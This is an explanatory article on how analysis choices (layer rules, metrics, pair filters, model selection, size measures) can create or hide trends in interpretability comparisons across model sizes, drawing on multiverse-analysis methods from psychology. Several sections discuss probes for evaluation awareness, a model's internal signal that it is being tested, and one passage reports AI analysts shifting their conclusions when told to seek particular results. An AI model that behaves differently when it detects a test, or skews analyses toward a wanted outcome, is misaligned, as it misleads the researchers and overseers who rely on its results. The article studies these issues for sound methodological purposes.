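# Researcher degrees of freedom in interpretability comparisons across model sizes

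## What a comparison across model sizes measures, and where choices enter

Interpretability research studies how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers ask which parts of a language model carry out a task and what information the model's internal states hold. Developers often release language models as a model series, a family of models trained in similar ways but differing in size. Size usually means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, for instance, runs from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 72 billion (72B).

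A cross-scale claim is a claim that something inside a model changes, or stays the same, as model size increases. Such claims matter because detailed work is easiest on small models, while many of the models people rely on are large. To make the comparison, researchers must decide which models to include, where inside each one to measure, and how to turn the measurements into a trend. Many of these decisions have defensible alternatives, which can weaken or reverse the trend.

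### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network assigns a vector (a long list of numbers) to each token's position in the sequence and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) uses $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at layer $l$ and position $i$. The vectors can be arranged in a grid, with token positions running across, layers running upward, and one vector in each cell.

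Each layer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it, so the vector at layer 20 is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The network's components pass information to one another through it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes each component as reading from the stream and adding its output back.

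Most of those components are attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network that works on one position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the available tokens, then brings in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The weights sum to 1, which is why *AtPatch* (2026) treats them as a probability distribution. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and some have recognisable functions. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes heads that link verbs to their direct objects, and "induction heads", which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, induction heads make B more likely as the next token.

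Larger models generally have more layers, more attention heads and longer activation vectors. Layer 12 of a small model therefore has no exact counterpart in a large one. Researchers often compare layers at the same relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers.

### Patching, probes and circuits

At the end of the stack, the network computes a score for every token that could come next. This score is the token's logit, $z_t$, and the probability of the token is

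$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The logit difference between two candidate answers $a$ and $b$ is $z_a - z_b$, which equals $\log\,[p(a)/p(b)]$. The model gives both answers the same probability when the difference is zero, and $a$ is about 2.7 times as likely as $b$ when it is +1. All other tokens cancel out, so the difference depends only on the logits of these two answers.

Activation patching uses a number like this to find out which internal states matter to an answer. It starts from a prompt pair, two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) uses two conversations that differ in one token. In both, the model has answered "Is chess a sport?" and is then asked "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong sets the first answer by hand, to Yes in one conversation and No in the other. The score is the log-odds of Yes against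 No on the second question, in effect a logit difference that pools the spellings of each word.

Patching then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the version with Yes, and the researcher saves its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the version with No.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the No version again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual.

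Suppose, with invented figures, that the log-odds are 2.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The patch has restored 1.5 of the 3.0 points between the two conversations, or half the effect. Armstrong estimates this share across many prompt pairs at once. In the Qwen models, patching the answer token restores nearly the whole effect until between 35% and 65% of the way up the network. The share then drops steeply because later positions have already picked up the information. Models can therefore be compared on the size of a patch's effect or on its location in the network.

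If patching a head moves a logit difference by +0.5, that figure was measured with the rest of the network in one particular state. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that explanations often reuse such a figure as though it carried over to other states, which patching one site at a time generally cannot test. A direct test on one well-known pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small found that the effect did carry over almost unchanged, but that result is evidence only about those heads in that model.

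A probe is a direction or simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, builds one for "evaluation awareness", information inside the model that distinguishes a test from ordinary deployment. Manek starts with 203 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair labelled as evaluation and the other as deployment. At each layer, Manek averages the activations for each label and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. Projecting a new text's activations onto that direction gives the text a score.

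The usual summary of how well such scores separate two classes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative item, with a tie counting as half. If two positive items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative items score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairings are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so stretching them all leaves it unchanged, whereas a logit difference has no upper limit and grows if a model simply becomes more confident. A high AUROC shows that information is available at a layer but, as Manek acknowledges, not that the model uses it there. Determining whether it does requires an intervention such as patching.

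A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Makou and colleagues require the subset to be sparse and to recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they acknowledge that what counts as the circuit depends on the method used to find it. Their main task is copying, in which the model should produce D after A B C D … A B C. Their search algorithm starts from the whole network and repeatedly deletes the connections whose patching changes the output least. They used it to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Many of these circuits had different wiring but performed interchangeable computations, so a difference in wiring between model sizes need not mean a difference in mechanism.

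### The four forms of a cross-scale claim

The simplest claim across model sizes is that a measured property gets stronger or weaker with size. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for grammatical sentences succeeded on 13.4% of 67 datasets in Pythia-14m, the weakest of 25 models, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, the strongest. Parameter count was the best predictor of the success rate, but these two models come from different families, so the gap between them is not the effect of size alone. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same kind of claim about evaluation awareness. Manek disputes that claim.

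A mechanism may instead move to another depth. Manek reports that evaluation awareness is easiest to read from late layers in smaller models and from early layers in larger ones. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer is at a relative depth of 0.96 in the 1.5B model and 0.97 in the 3B, compared with 0.021 in the 14B and 0.031 in the 32B. The 0.5B model fits the pattern less well, with its best layer at 0.33.

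Claims about concentration describe how many components a mechanism is spread across. Armstrong ranks attention heads by their part in carrying the first answer's influence to the second. The top ten carry all of it in the three smallest instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow requests), but only 28–40% at 70–72B. By this ten-head count, the mechanism is more spread out in large models. But ten heads are a much smaller fraction of a large model's total, so a study that took the top 1% of heads might find a gentler trend. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a different mechanism. It compares two models, and head activity on a video dataset looks more concentrated in the 4B model than in the 2B one.

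Finally, a study may claim that nothing important changes with size. In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), probes for personality concepts had very similar accuracy profiles across depth in smaller and larger models between 2B and 8B. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) calls the best probing depth "remarkably stable" across models and sizes, at 50–70% of the network. The best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama3 and Gemma3. Whether a 20-point gap counts as stable depends on how the result will be used, so claims of this kind need to specify a tolerance.

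A single study can support several of these forms of claim. Besides the spreading heads, Armstrong finds that removing one direction from the residual stream leaves at most 17% of the effect in all 22 models, which is a claim of sameness. The similarity between two questions' directions also predicts how strongly one answer sways the other, and does so better in larger models, which is a claim of strengthening. These findings are compatible because they concern three different quantities, but the claim that "the mechanism changes with scale" can't be tested until someone specifies which quantity is meant.

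### Researcher degrees of freedom

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the many decisions researchers make when collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. To show how badly these decisions could distort results, they ran an experiment with 20 students and, by choosing among analyses, obtained a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger.

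They also simulated data with no effect, where a test at the usual threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. Being able to choose between two outcome measures raised the rate to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% with the option to add ten observations per group after a first look, 11.7% with flexible use of a control variable, and 12.6% with the freedom to drop one of three conditions. With all four combined, it was 61%. Interpretability researchers have closely similar choices: they can use two metrics for the same effect, add prompts after a disappointing first run, choose whether to correct for baseline ability, or leave out a model size because it behaved oddly.

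Simmons and colleagues wrote that such behaviour is "not the by-product of malicious intent" and attributed it to ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with a wish to find something. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) acknowledged that they, like other researchers, had dropped measures, conditions or participants to reach significance.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) extends the argument to researchers who run only one analysis. Write $T(y;\phi)$ for the result of analysing data $y$ under a set of choices $\phi$. A researcher who fishes computes $T$ under many values of $\phi$ and reports the best, while one who fixes $\phi$ beforehand computes it once. Gelman and Loken thought that much published work lay between the two, at $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the researcher runs one analysis but its details depend on the data. With other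 data, the same honest researcher would have chosen other details that seemed just as reasonable. The reported p-value doesn't account for the analyses that other data would have led to. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (Gelman, 2018) makes explicit that choices made while preparing the data count as much as the choice of statistical test.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an unusually candid account of an analysis choice made after seeing results. Its preregistered hypothesis (one put on record before the test) was that a probe starts to work at an earlier layer in larger models. The protocol called for measurements at five depths and took the first with an AUROC of at least 0.65 as the starting point. After seeing the coarse results, the team moved to 21 depths and a rule requiring two consecutive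 successes. They fixed the new rule before running the finer sweep, and they disclosed the order of events. The new rule is easy to defend, probably easier than the old one, but they might never have written it if the coarse results had been different.

Psychologists have since developed ways to report such alternatives. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, from models and prompts to the final statistic. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the multiverse analysis, which runs and reports all the defensible specifications instead of one. A specification curve, from *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), plots the results of all specifications from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each result shown beneath it. The number of specifications grows quickly. In an example from *Multicurious*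 (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), four decisions with two or three options each already make 36 analyses. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommended the same approach for machine learning, mainly for training settings.

### Why comparisons across sizes are more exposed

Gelman and Loken expected forking paths to do the most damage where samples are small and measurements noisy, and little where real differences are large. For a trend with model size, the sample is the set of models. Manek studies six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, which is denser coverage than some earlier work had. Adding prompts doesn't enlarge this sample. Armstrong's 3,600 question pairs make the estimate for each model more precise, but the sample is still 22 models from four families.

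A trend across only a few models is weak evidence that size affects a measurement. If noise alone set the order, three models would still form a perfect rising or falling sequence one time in three, since two of their six possible orders qualify. For four models the chance is one in twelve, and for six it is one in 360. If a researcher with three models tries four independent analyses, the chance that at least one produces a perfect sequence is $1-(2/3)^4$, or about 80%. Real analyses of the same models overlap, so the true chance would be lower, though still high enough to be a concern.

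The other difficulty is particular to comparisons. The measured value at size $N$ can be written as $m(N) = \theta(N) + b(N)$, where $\theta$ is the quantity of interest and $b$ is the bias that the procedure introduces. In a study of one model, $b$ shifts a single estimate. In a comparison, a bias that is equal at every size cancels out, but one that varies with size adds its own slope to the trend. The analysis can then produce an artefactual trend, which appears without any change in the mechanism. The cause is often that an identical rule was applied to every model, even though this seems like the fair way to avoid the problem.

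The rule "use the best layer" tends to favor larger models by luck alone. They usually have more layers, and the highest of a set of noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores. Armstrong guards against this by choosing layers and heads on half of the test subjects and reporting results on the other half.

A fixed threshold can make a mechanism that is only stronger in a larger model appear to have moved earlier in the network. For example, a probe might reach an AUROC of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a small model's depth, and 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 at the same relative depths in a large model. The signal builds up in the same proportions in both models, but is twice as far above chance (0.50) at each point in the large one. A threshold of 0.65 would nevertheless put the starting point at 75% of depth in the small model and 50% in the large one.

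Keeping only correct answers gives each model size a different set of prompts, because a small model gets fewer items right and those are mostly the easy ones. Rules that discard unusable replies have a similar effect. When Manek asked models directly whether a text came from a test, requiring a readable answer kept 60% of the replies from Llama 3.2's 1B model and 97.5% from its 3B model. Filtering pairs this way can change a trend by itself. It can also remove a model from part of a comparison. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the 0.5B model had too few usable items to fit a probe in two task categories, so the series for those categories began at the next size up.

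## Stating the claim and listing the defensible analyses

To test the claim that a mechanism "moves earlier in larger models", a researcher first has to choose the quantity to compute for each model, the population of models the claim covers, and the trend statistic, a single number that summarises how the quantity changes with model size.

### One claim, two analyses

Suppose the mechanism is the one Armstrong studied, through which a model's first answer influences its second. "It moves earlier" could mean either of these:

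- In larger models, a probe can first read the earlier answer from the final token at a smaller relative depth.
- In larger models, later tokens finish picking up the earlier answer at a smaller relative depth.

To test the claim about reading, a researcher labels conversations by their first answer, fits a probe at every layer and records the first layer where the probe succeeds. To test the claim about picking up, the researcher uses pairs of prompts, patches the answer token at each layer and records the depth at which the restored share of the effect drops below half. The two results can differ and both be correct. For example, information might start to reach the final token earlier in larger models, while the transfer finishes at the same relative depth in all of them.

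Both wordings also depend on measuring depth as a fraction of the network's layers. If the transfer finishes at layer 12 of 24 in a small model and layer 18 of 48 in a large one, it finishes earlier in the large model by relative depth (0.375 versus 0.50), but after six more layers of processing.

The trend statistic needs the same care. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the values. It runs from −1 (the quantity falls at every step up in size) to +1 (it rises at every step). Relative depths of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 at four sizes give a perfect −1, although the mechanism moved by only 3% of the network's depth. A claim that it moves *much* earlier needs a slope, which measures how much relative depth changes with model size.

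An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, treat the choice of estimand as another researcher degree of freedom, which researchers may exercise unwittingly because verbal claims are often ambiguous. Researchers who haven't settled the wording of their claim can run both depth analyses, report the one that showed movement, and not notice that they have switched questions.

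### Which choices belong together

Once the claim is fixed, the researcher lists the ways of measuring it. Steegen et al. demonstrated this on someone else's data, from two studies of whether fertility affects single and partnered women's religiosity and politics differently. The published analysis of the first study, with 275 women, had found such a difference for religiosity (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. identified five choices behind that number:

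- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options)
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two)
- who counts as single (three)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two)

That makes 180 combinations. They dropped 60 that calculated cycle length differently from one step to the next, and ran the remaining 120. Only seven gave a p-value below 0.05.

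They recommend including every plausible option, even those that seem somewhat less plausible than others, and dropping a choice only when one option is clearly the most appropriate. They also recommend removing choices by measuring better, which they call deflating the multiverse. For example, the questionnaire answer "dating or involved with only one partner" could describe a single woman or a partnered one, and a clearer question would have cut the 120 analyses to 40. In interpretability, using prompts whose answers are single tokens in every model similarly removes the need to decide how to pool different spellings.

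"Plausible" is a loose standard, though, and Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, objected that it gave researchers little help in deciding what was truly arbitrary. They sort choices into three types:

- **Equivalent (Type E).** The options should give the same answer apart from noise. They belong in one multiverse.
- **Not equivalent (Type N).** Evidence or theory favours some options over others. The worse ones stay out, or go into a separate analysis if they are interesting for another reason.
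- **Uncertain (Type U).** The researcher has no good grounds for calling the options equivalent, or suspects they differ but can't tell which is better. The researcher should explore the alternatives separately.

Two options may not be equivalent because one measures the concept better, they estimate different effects, or one is much less precise. For example, a filter that leaves 30 prompt pairs gives a noisier estimate than one that leaves 300.

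Del Giudice and Gangestad tested the scheme on simulated data for 300 people, in which inflammation had a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They first combined the options mechanically, crossing 19 ways of using four blood markers with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, so anyone relying on it would have concluded there was no effect.

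They then classified each choice, which left two combined blood measures and three outlier rules, or six specifications. They were still unsure whether to control for fatigue. If fatigue is a result of both inflammation and depression, controlling for it biases the estimate. If it is a step on the path from inflammation to depression, the direct effect can't be estimated without controlling for it. They therefore ran the six specifications both ways. Leaving fatigue out gave estimates between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly below 0.20 because the blood markers are imperfect measures. Controlling for it gave estimates between −0.04 and 0.01. In the simulation, fatigue was a result of both inflammation and depression, but they could not have learned that from the data alone.

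Comparisons across model sizes raise a similar problem when researchers correct for how well each model performs the task. If larger models are more accurate because they have a stronger mechanism, the correction removes part of the trend under study. If accuracy rises for other reasons and inflates the measurement, omitting the correction exaggerates the trend. The corrected and uncorrected analyses therefore belong in separate multiverses, each labelled with its assumption.

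Short and colleagues distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones. An analysis is defensible if it could pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper. Two analyses are equivalent if a researcher can treat them as interchangeable for a stated purpose. The paper's example is a memory or perception task scored either by the proportion of correct responses or by d′, a measure that corrects for a person's tendency to favour one response. Both scores are common in published work, but they measure different things. A set of defensible analyses can be used to find out whether published disagreements come from differences in method, but a claim about one particular effect requires the narrower set of equivalent analyses.

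Real choices are harder to sort than the scheme suggests. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study that used a language model to detect personality traits in German politicians' speech and then related those traits to party ideology. The original team had picked the model that scored best on a labelled test set. Linde and colleagues included the alternatives too, although they are inferior by that criterion and should be excluded, arguing that test accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are spread evenly across parties, which matters for the ideology result. They acknowledge that others could object. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common, and warn that without preregistration, researchers could call options equivalent whenever that suits their result.

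### Finding the options and combining them

Researchers usually take the options from published practice because this limits their freedom to invent alternatives that favour a conclusion. Steegen et al. took theirs, where possible, from other papers by the team they were re-examining. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of circuits in GPT-2 small, Mahale (2026) took every option for every choice from published implementations.

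Precedent is a limited guide to which analyses are defensible. Short and colleagues point out that a literature search inherits publication bias, so it may miss methods that tended to give null results. A common method can also be unsuited to the data at hand. They suggest checking each analysis against a minimum standard of quality, such as the reliability of its measurements, but warn against using effect size as the standard, since a biased method can produce a large effect. A researcher therefore can't drop a layer rule for giving a flat trend.

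AI systems can now propose the options too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis produced many defensible analyses with meaningfully different conclusions, and no one had to list the specifications by hand. Instructing the analysts to search for particular results shifted their conclusions substantially, and screening by an AI auditor reduced the shift but didn't remove it. A researcher who generates a set of analyses this way should publish the prompts along with the code.

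The simplest way to combine choices is to cross them, pairing every option for one choice with every option for the others. This goes wrong when an option has meaning only alongside certain others. Mahale's grid included seven ways of disabling part of the network and four ways of producing corrupted prompts, but two of the seven methods never use corrupted prompts. Crossing would have run each of those two methods' analyses four times under different labels, giving the methods four times their proper weight in any average. Mahale instead nested the prompt choice within the five methods that use it, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations rather than 28. The planned grid therefore had 18,480 specifications rather than 23,520, which avoided 5,040 exact duplicates.

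Linde and colleagues had a more elaborate set of options, which included prompted language models, fine-tuned models and support vector machines (an older kind of text classifier). Reducing words to their stems was an option only for the support vector machines, and the learning rate applied only to the fine-tuned models. They nested each choice under the method it applied to, which gave 960 specifications.

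Some combinations are bad even though each choice is fine alone. Short and colleagues give the example of strict outlier removal in a small sample, followed by a complex statistical model. The counterpart here would be a strict pair filter applied to a model that gets few items right, followed by a probe that needs hundreds of examples. The researcher should exclude such combinations before running anything and list them with the reasons.

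### How wide the set should be

Critics argue that a large multiverse can hide a good analysis among poor ones. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is always better, only one of the 32 specifications (about 3%) uses the better option every time. Del Giudice and Gangestad give the example of a study of teenagers' well-being and digital technology that included more than 15,000 measures made from fragments of longer questionnaires. They estimated that a single question from one 25-question questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the full questionnaire.

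The largest dispute concerns a political science multiverse analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, which Linde and colleagues put at 3.6 billion combinations. Ganslmeier and Vlandas concluded that results in the field vary widely with the choice of model. According to Rohrer and colleagues, Auspurg reanalysed the multiverse and found that many of its models were unjustified once the target was clear, and that those models had produced much of the variability.

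A narrow set of analyses can mislead in the other direction by making a fragile result look robust. Linde and colleagues imagine calculating the mean of a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out one observation near the middle. The million results would agree almost perfectly but show nothing about robustness. An interpretability researcher could do something similar by measuring a 24-layer model at relative depths of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which all round to layer 12.

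Rohrer and colleagues reply that how wide a multiverse should be depends on its purpose. To criticise a body of research, it can make sense to include analyses with different estimands, provided other researchers might plausibly have run them. To draw a conclusion about the world, every analysis needs to address the same question. They doubt that a multiverse can settle a dispute between people who disagree about what belongs in it. Orben and Przybylski used one on three datasets and concluded that any link between technology use and teenagers' well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues built another from the same datasets and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being in girls. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about Rohrer and colleagues' paper, Jessica Hullman adds that agreeing on a whole multiverse should be no easier than agreeing on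 a single analysis, and cautions against using one to put off hard decisions.

Short and colleagues accept that both dangers are real. They recommend stating the goal first, then recording every option considered, including the rejected ones, with enough explanation for a reader to challenge the decision. This still requires judgement, but Steegen et al. had already argued that presenting only one arbitrary analysis is much more misleading.

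The risk of burying a good analysis also depends on how people read the results. *IPMAN* (2026) reports that scholars tend to favour using a multiverse to learn about the specifications and to oppose using it to estimate the effect. In the inflammation simulation, the median of all 1,216 results was badly misleading, but a plot arranged by analysis choice still showed that controlling for fatigue tended to reverse the sign. A wide set of analyses does less harm when the researcher reports results by analysis choice, although readers still have to judge which choices were sound.

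### An example grid of 54 specifications

The example claim is about strength: *within one model series, patching a single layer's attention output moves the answer more in larger models.* The layer rule determines where to measure that strength, whereas for a claim about depth, changing the rule could change the quantity being measured.

Suppose the series has six model sizes and the two prompts in each pair have different correct answers. The researcher saves what one layer's attention heads add to the residual stream in the clean run, then patches it into the corrupted run at one token position. The trend statistic is the rank correlation between parameter count and the average effect. Unlike a slope, whose units would change with the metric, a rank correlation is always on a scale from −1 to +1.

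| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Layer rule | (1) The layer with the largest effect, chosen on separate prompt pairs; (2) the layer nearest a relative depth of 0.5; (3) the average over all layers between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Position rule | (1) The token that differs between the two prompts; (2) the final token |
| Metric | (1) Change in the logit difference; (2) that change as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs; (3) change in the probability of the clean prompt's answer |
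| Pair filter | (1) All pairs; (2) pairs that the model being measured answers correctly; (3) pairs that every model in the series answers correctly |

Crossing these gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 specifications. If a model barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair, the gap between its clean and corrupted runs is close to zero, and dividing by that gap gives an enormous share. This is most likely when the filter keeps all pairs. The researcher can avoid the problem by dividing the total change over all pairs by the total gap, and so keep all 54 specifications.

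Are the options for each choice equivalent, or do they change the question?

The **position rule**, the choice of which token to patch, changes what the experiment tests. Patching the token that differs between prompts tests processing where the feature enters the prompt, while patching the final token tests what reaches the position where the model produces its answer. One effect could strengthen with model size while the other doesn't.

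**Metric.** The logit difference and the probability both measure how far the answer moves, but on different scales. The share measures what fraction of a model's total effect one layer can restore. If a larger model has a bigger total effect spread over more layers, the movement could rise while the share falls.

It is uncertain whether the choice of layer rule will change the result. The three rules should agree if the mechanism stays at the same relative depth in every model. If the mechanism moves away from the middle as models grow, the effect at depth 0.5 will shrink even though the largest effect at any layer is unchanged. The researcher can check for this by plotting the effect at every layer.

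The choice of pair filter is also uncertain, because every option has a flaw. Keeping all pairs includes cases where the model fails the task and may not be using the mechanism. Keeping only the pairs each model answers correctly gives every size a different set of prompts, while keeping only those that all models answer correctly leaves mostly items that are easy for the smallest model.

None of the four choices is plainly arbitrary, so a single average over the 54 results would have no clear meaning. The full grid can still be used to check whether a paper that made other defensible choices could have reported a different trend. To assess the claim itself, the researcher should divide the grid by position and by whether the metric measures movement or share. At each position, 18 specifications measure movement and nine measure share. Only the movement specifications are relevant to the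 claim as worded, and the claim should also name the position. Within each group, the researcher reports the results separately by layer rule and pair filter.

Running the full grid takes little more compute than running part of it, because each patched run produces the logits for all three metrics and the researcher can apply the filters afterwards. Only the different layers and positions need separate runs.

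Linde and colleagues recommend a mix of choices about which data to use, how to measure the concept and which statistics to apply. The grid is unbalanced by that standard, because it varies the prompts and the measurements but not the trend statistic, the six models or the use of parameter count as the measure of size.

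## Choosing the models and the measure of size

The choice of models and size measure matters because developers change several things at once when they enlarge a model, and any of these changes can produce a trend with parameter count.

### What changes along with parameter count

The openly released Pythia models differ in shape as well as size, even though their developers tried to keep everything else the same. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes on about 300 billion tokens each, with the same text in the same order, the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same number of tokens per training step. In the table, width is the length of the vector at each token position, and the last column is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer.

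| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1,440 |

The peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, also falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest.

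The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model and fewer heads than the 160M model, which affects any claim that counts components. Ten heads are 7.8% of the heads in the 1B model but only 2.6% of those in the 410M and 1.4B models. If a mechanism used the same fraction of heads in these three models, Armstrong's top-ten measure would make it look most concentrated at 1B.

Families differ from one another in further ways:

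- **Tokeniser.** An answer that is one token in one family may be two in another, and the same prompt can have different numbers of positions. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, handled this by cutting the text only where both tokenisers place a boundary, then averaging each model's activations within each piece.
- **Attention design.** In Pythia, each layer's attention heads and MLP block work in parallel, so the MLP can't read what the heads in its own layer have just written. In many other transformers it can. Some models, including GPT-3, also alternate full attention with sparse attention, which lets a head see only some of the earlier tokens.
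- **Post-training.** Instruction tuning can change a mechanism, so a base model at one size and a tuned model at another don't make a clean comparison. Dravid and colleagues used only models without post-training.

When models of different sizes train on the same number of tokens, the smaller ones see more tokens per parameter. Pythia's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 21,000 per parameter for the 14M model and 25 for the 12B model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) followed five sizes through training and found that accuracy dropped between roughly steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, the largest of the five. A comparison of final checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) may therefore use small models that are past their peak accuracy.

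### Which number to use for size

A model's name usually gives its total parameter count. That total includes the embedding tables, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores for tokens. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these tables out for most analyses, which greatly reduces the count for small models. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) lists both counts. Outside the embeddings, Pythia-14M has 1.2 million parameters, or 8% of its total, while the 1.4B model has 1.2 billion, or 85%.

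From Pythia 14M to Pythia 1.4B, size grows about 100-fold in total parameters and 1,000-fold in non-embedding parameters. If a score rises by 0.6 over that range, the slope is 0.3 per tenfold increase in total parameters but 0.2 per tenfold increase in non-embedding parameters. A rank correlation within Pythia is the same with either count, because both put the models in the same order. Across families the order can change, since a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary needs larger embedding tables.

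### Whether to include Pythia-1B

Wang and colleagues studied how well a model's recent weight updates predict its next ones. They left Pythia-1B out of every statement about size, for three reasons:

- It is the only model in the series that the developers trained in bfloat16, a number format that trades precision for range. They switched to it after the training loss spiked in the format they used for the other models.
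- Its 16 layers put it out of order, between two models with 24.
- One of its released checkpoints, at step 116,000, holds the wrong weights.

All three are facts about how developers built or released the model. Because they don't depend on its results, they are better grounds for excluding it than its failure to fit the trend.

These reasons for excluding the 1B model don't apply equally to every study. Someone who uses only final checkpoints can ignore the faulty one. The number format affects any study of the model, and Wang and colleagues consider it enough reason to exclude the model, but they did not measure how much it changes their results. The model's odd depth also makes it useful, because the 1B and 1.4B models are the only two in the series with the same width. Only this pair lets researchers vary depth while holding width fixed, although the number of heads per layer also doubles.

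Wang and colleagues acknowledge this cost. They could still compare the 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same depth. One change in the predictability of the weights began at step 48,000 in the narrower model and had not begun by step 128,000 in the wider one. Without the 1B model, they had no similar comparison for depth, and they made no claim about depth. For most studies, it is defensible either to include or to exclude Pythia-1B, and the researcher should report the trend with and without it.

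### Separating width from depth

Pythia's 14M, 31M and 70M models all have six layers, so a trend across these three can't come from differences in depth. Their widths are 128, 256 and 512, and they share a peak learning rate.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*. Their measure is higher when gradients estimated from two separate samples of text are more likely to agree. These gradients give the direction in which a change to the activations would alter the model's error. Across ten training runs at each size, the measure rose from about 3 at the smallest width to 14 at the largest. It was also higher in the 6.9B model than in the 2.8B model, which both have 32 layers, but there was only one run of each. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing values between the two groups of models, because the groups differ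 in depth.

They also trained their own 32-layer models at six widths from 512 to 3,072, keeping the data, number of tokens and training settings fixed. The measure rose with width, from 3–4 to 9–10, although the ranges for neighbouring widths overlapped. Few interpretability researchers can afford to do this. The three small Pythia models are free to download, but they may be too small to have the mechanism under study.

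### Separating size from training data

Dravid and colleagues counted "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP block. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart, judged by the correlation of their activations on the same text. Across pairs of model families, the number of matches followed a power law,

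$$R = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the number of matches, $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Since it is below 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total.

Larger models in these families may also have seen more text or followed a different training recipe. To check whether these differences explained the trend, Dravid and colleagues took two training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M. They counted the matches between the two runs at seven checkpoints and fitted a separate power law at each checkpoint. Every Pythia model processes about 2 million tokens per step, so models at the same step have seen the same amount of text.

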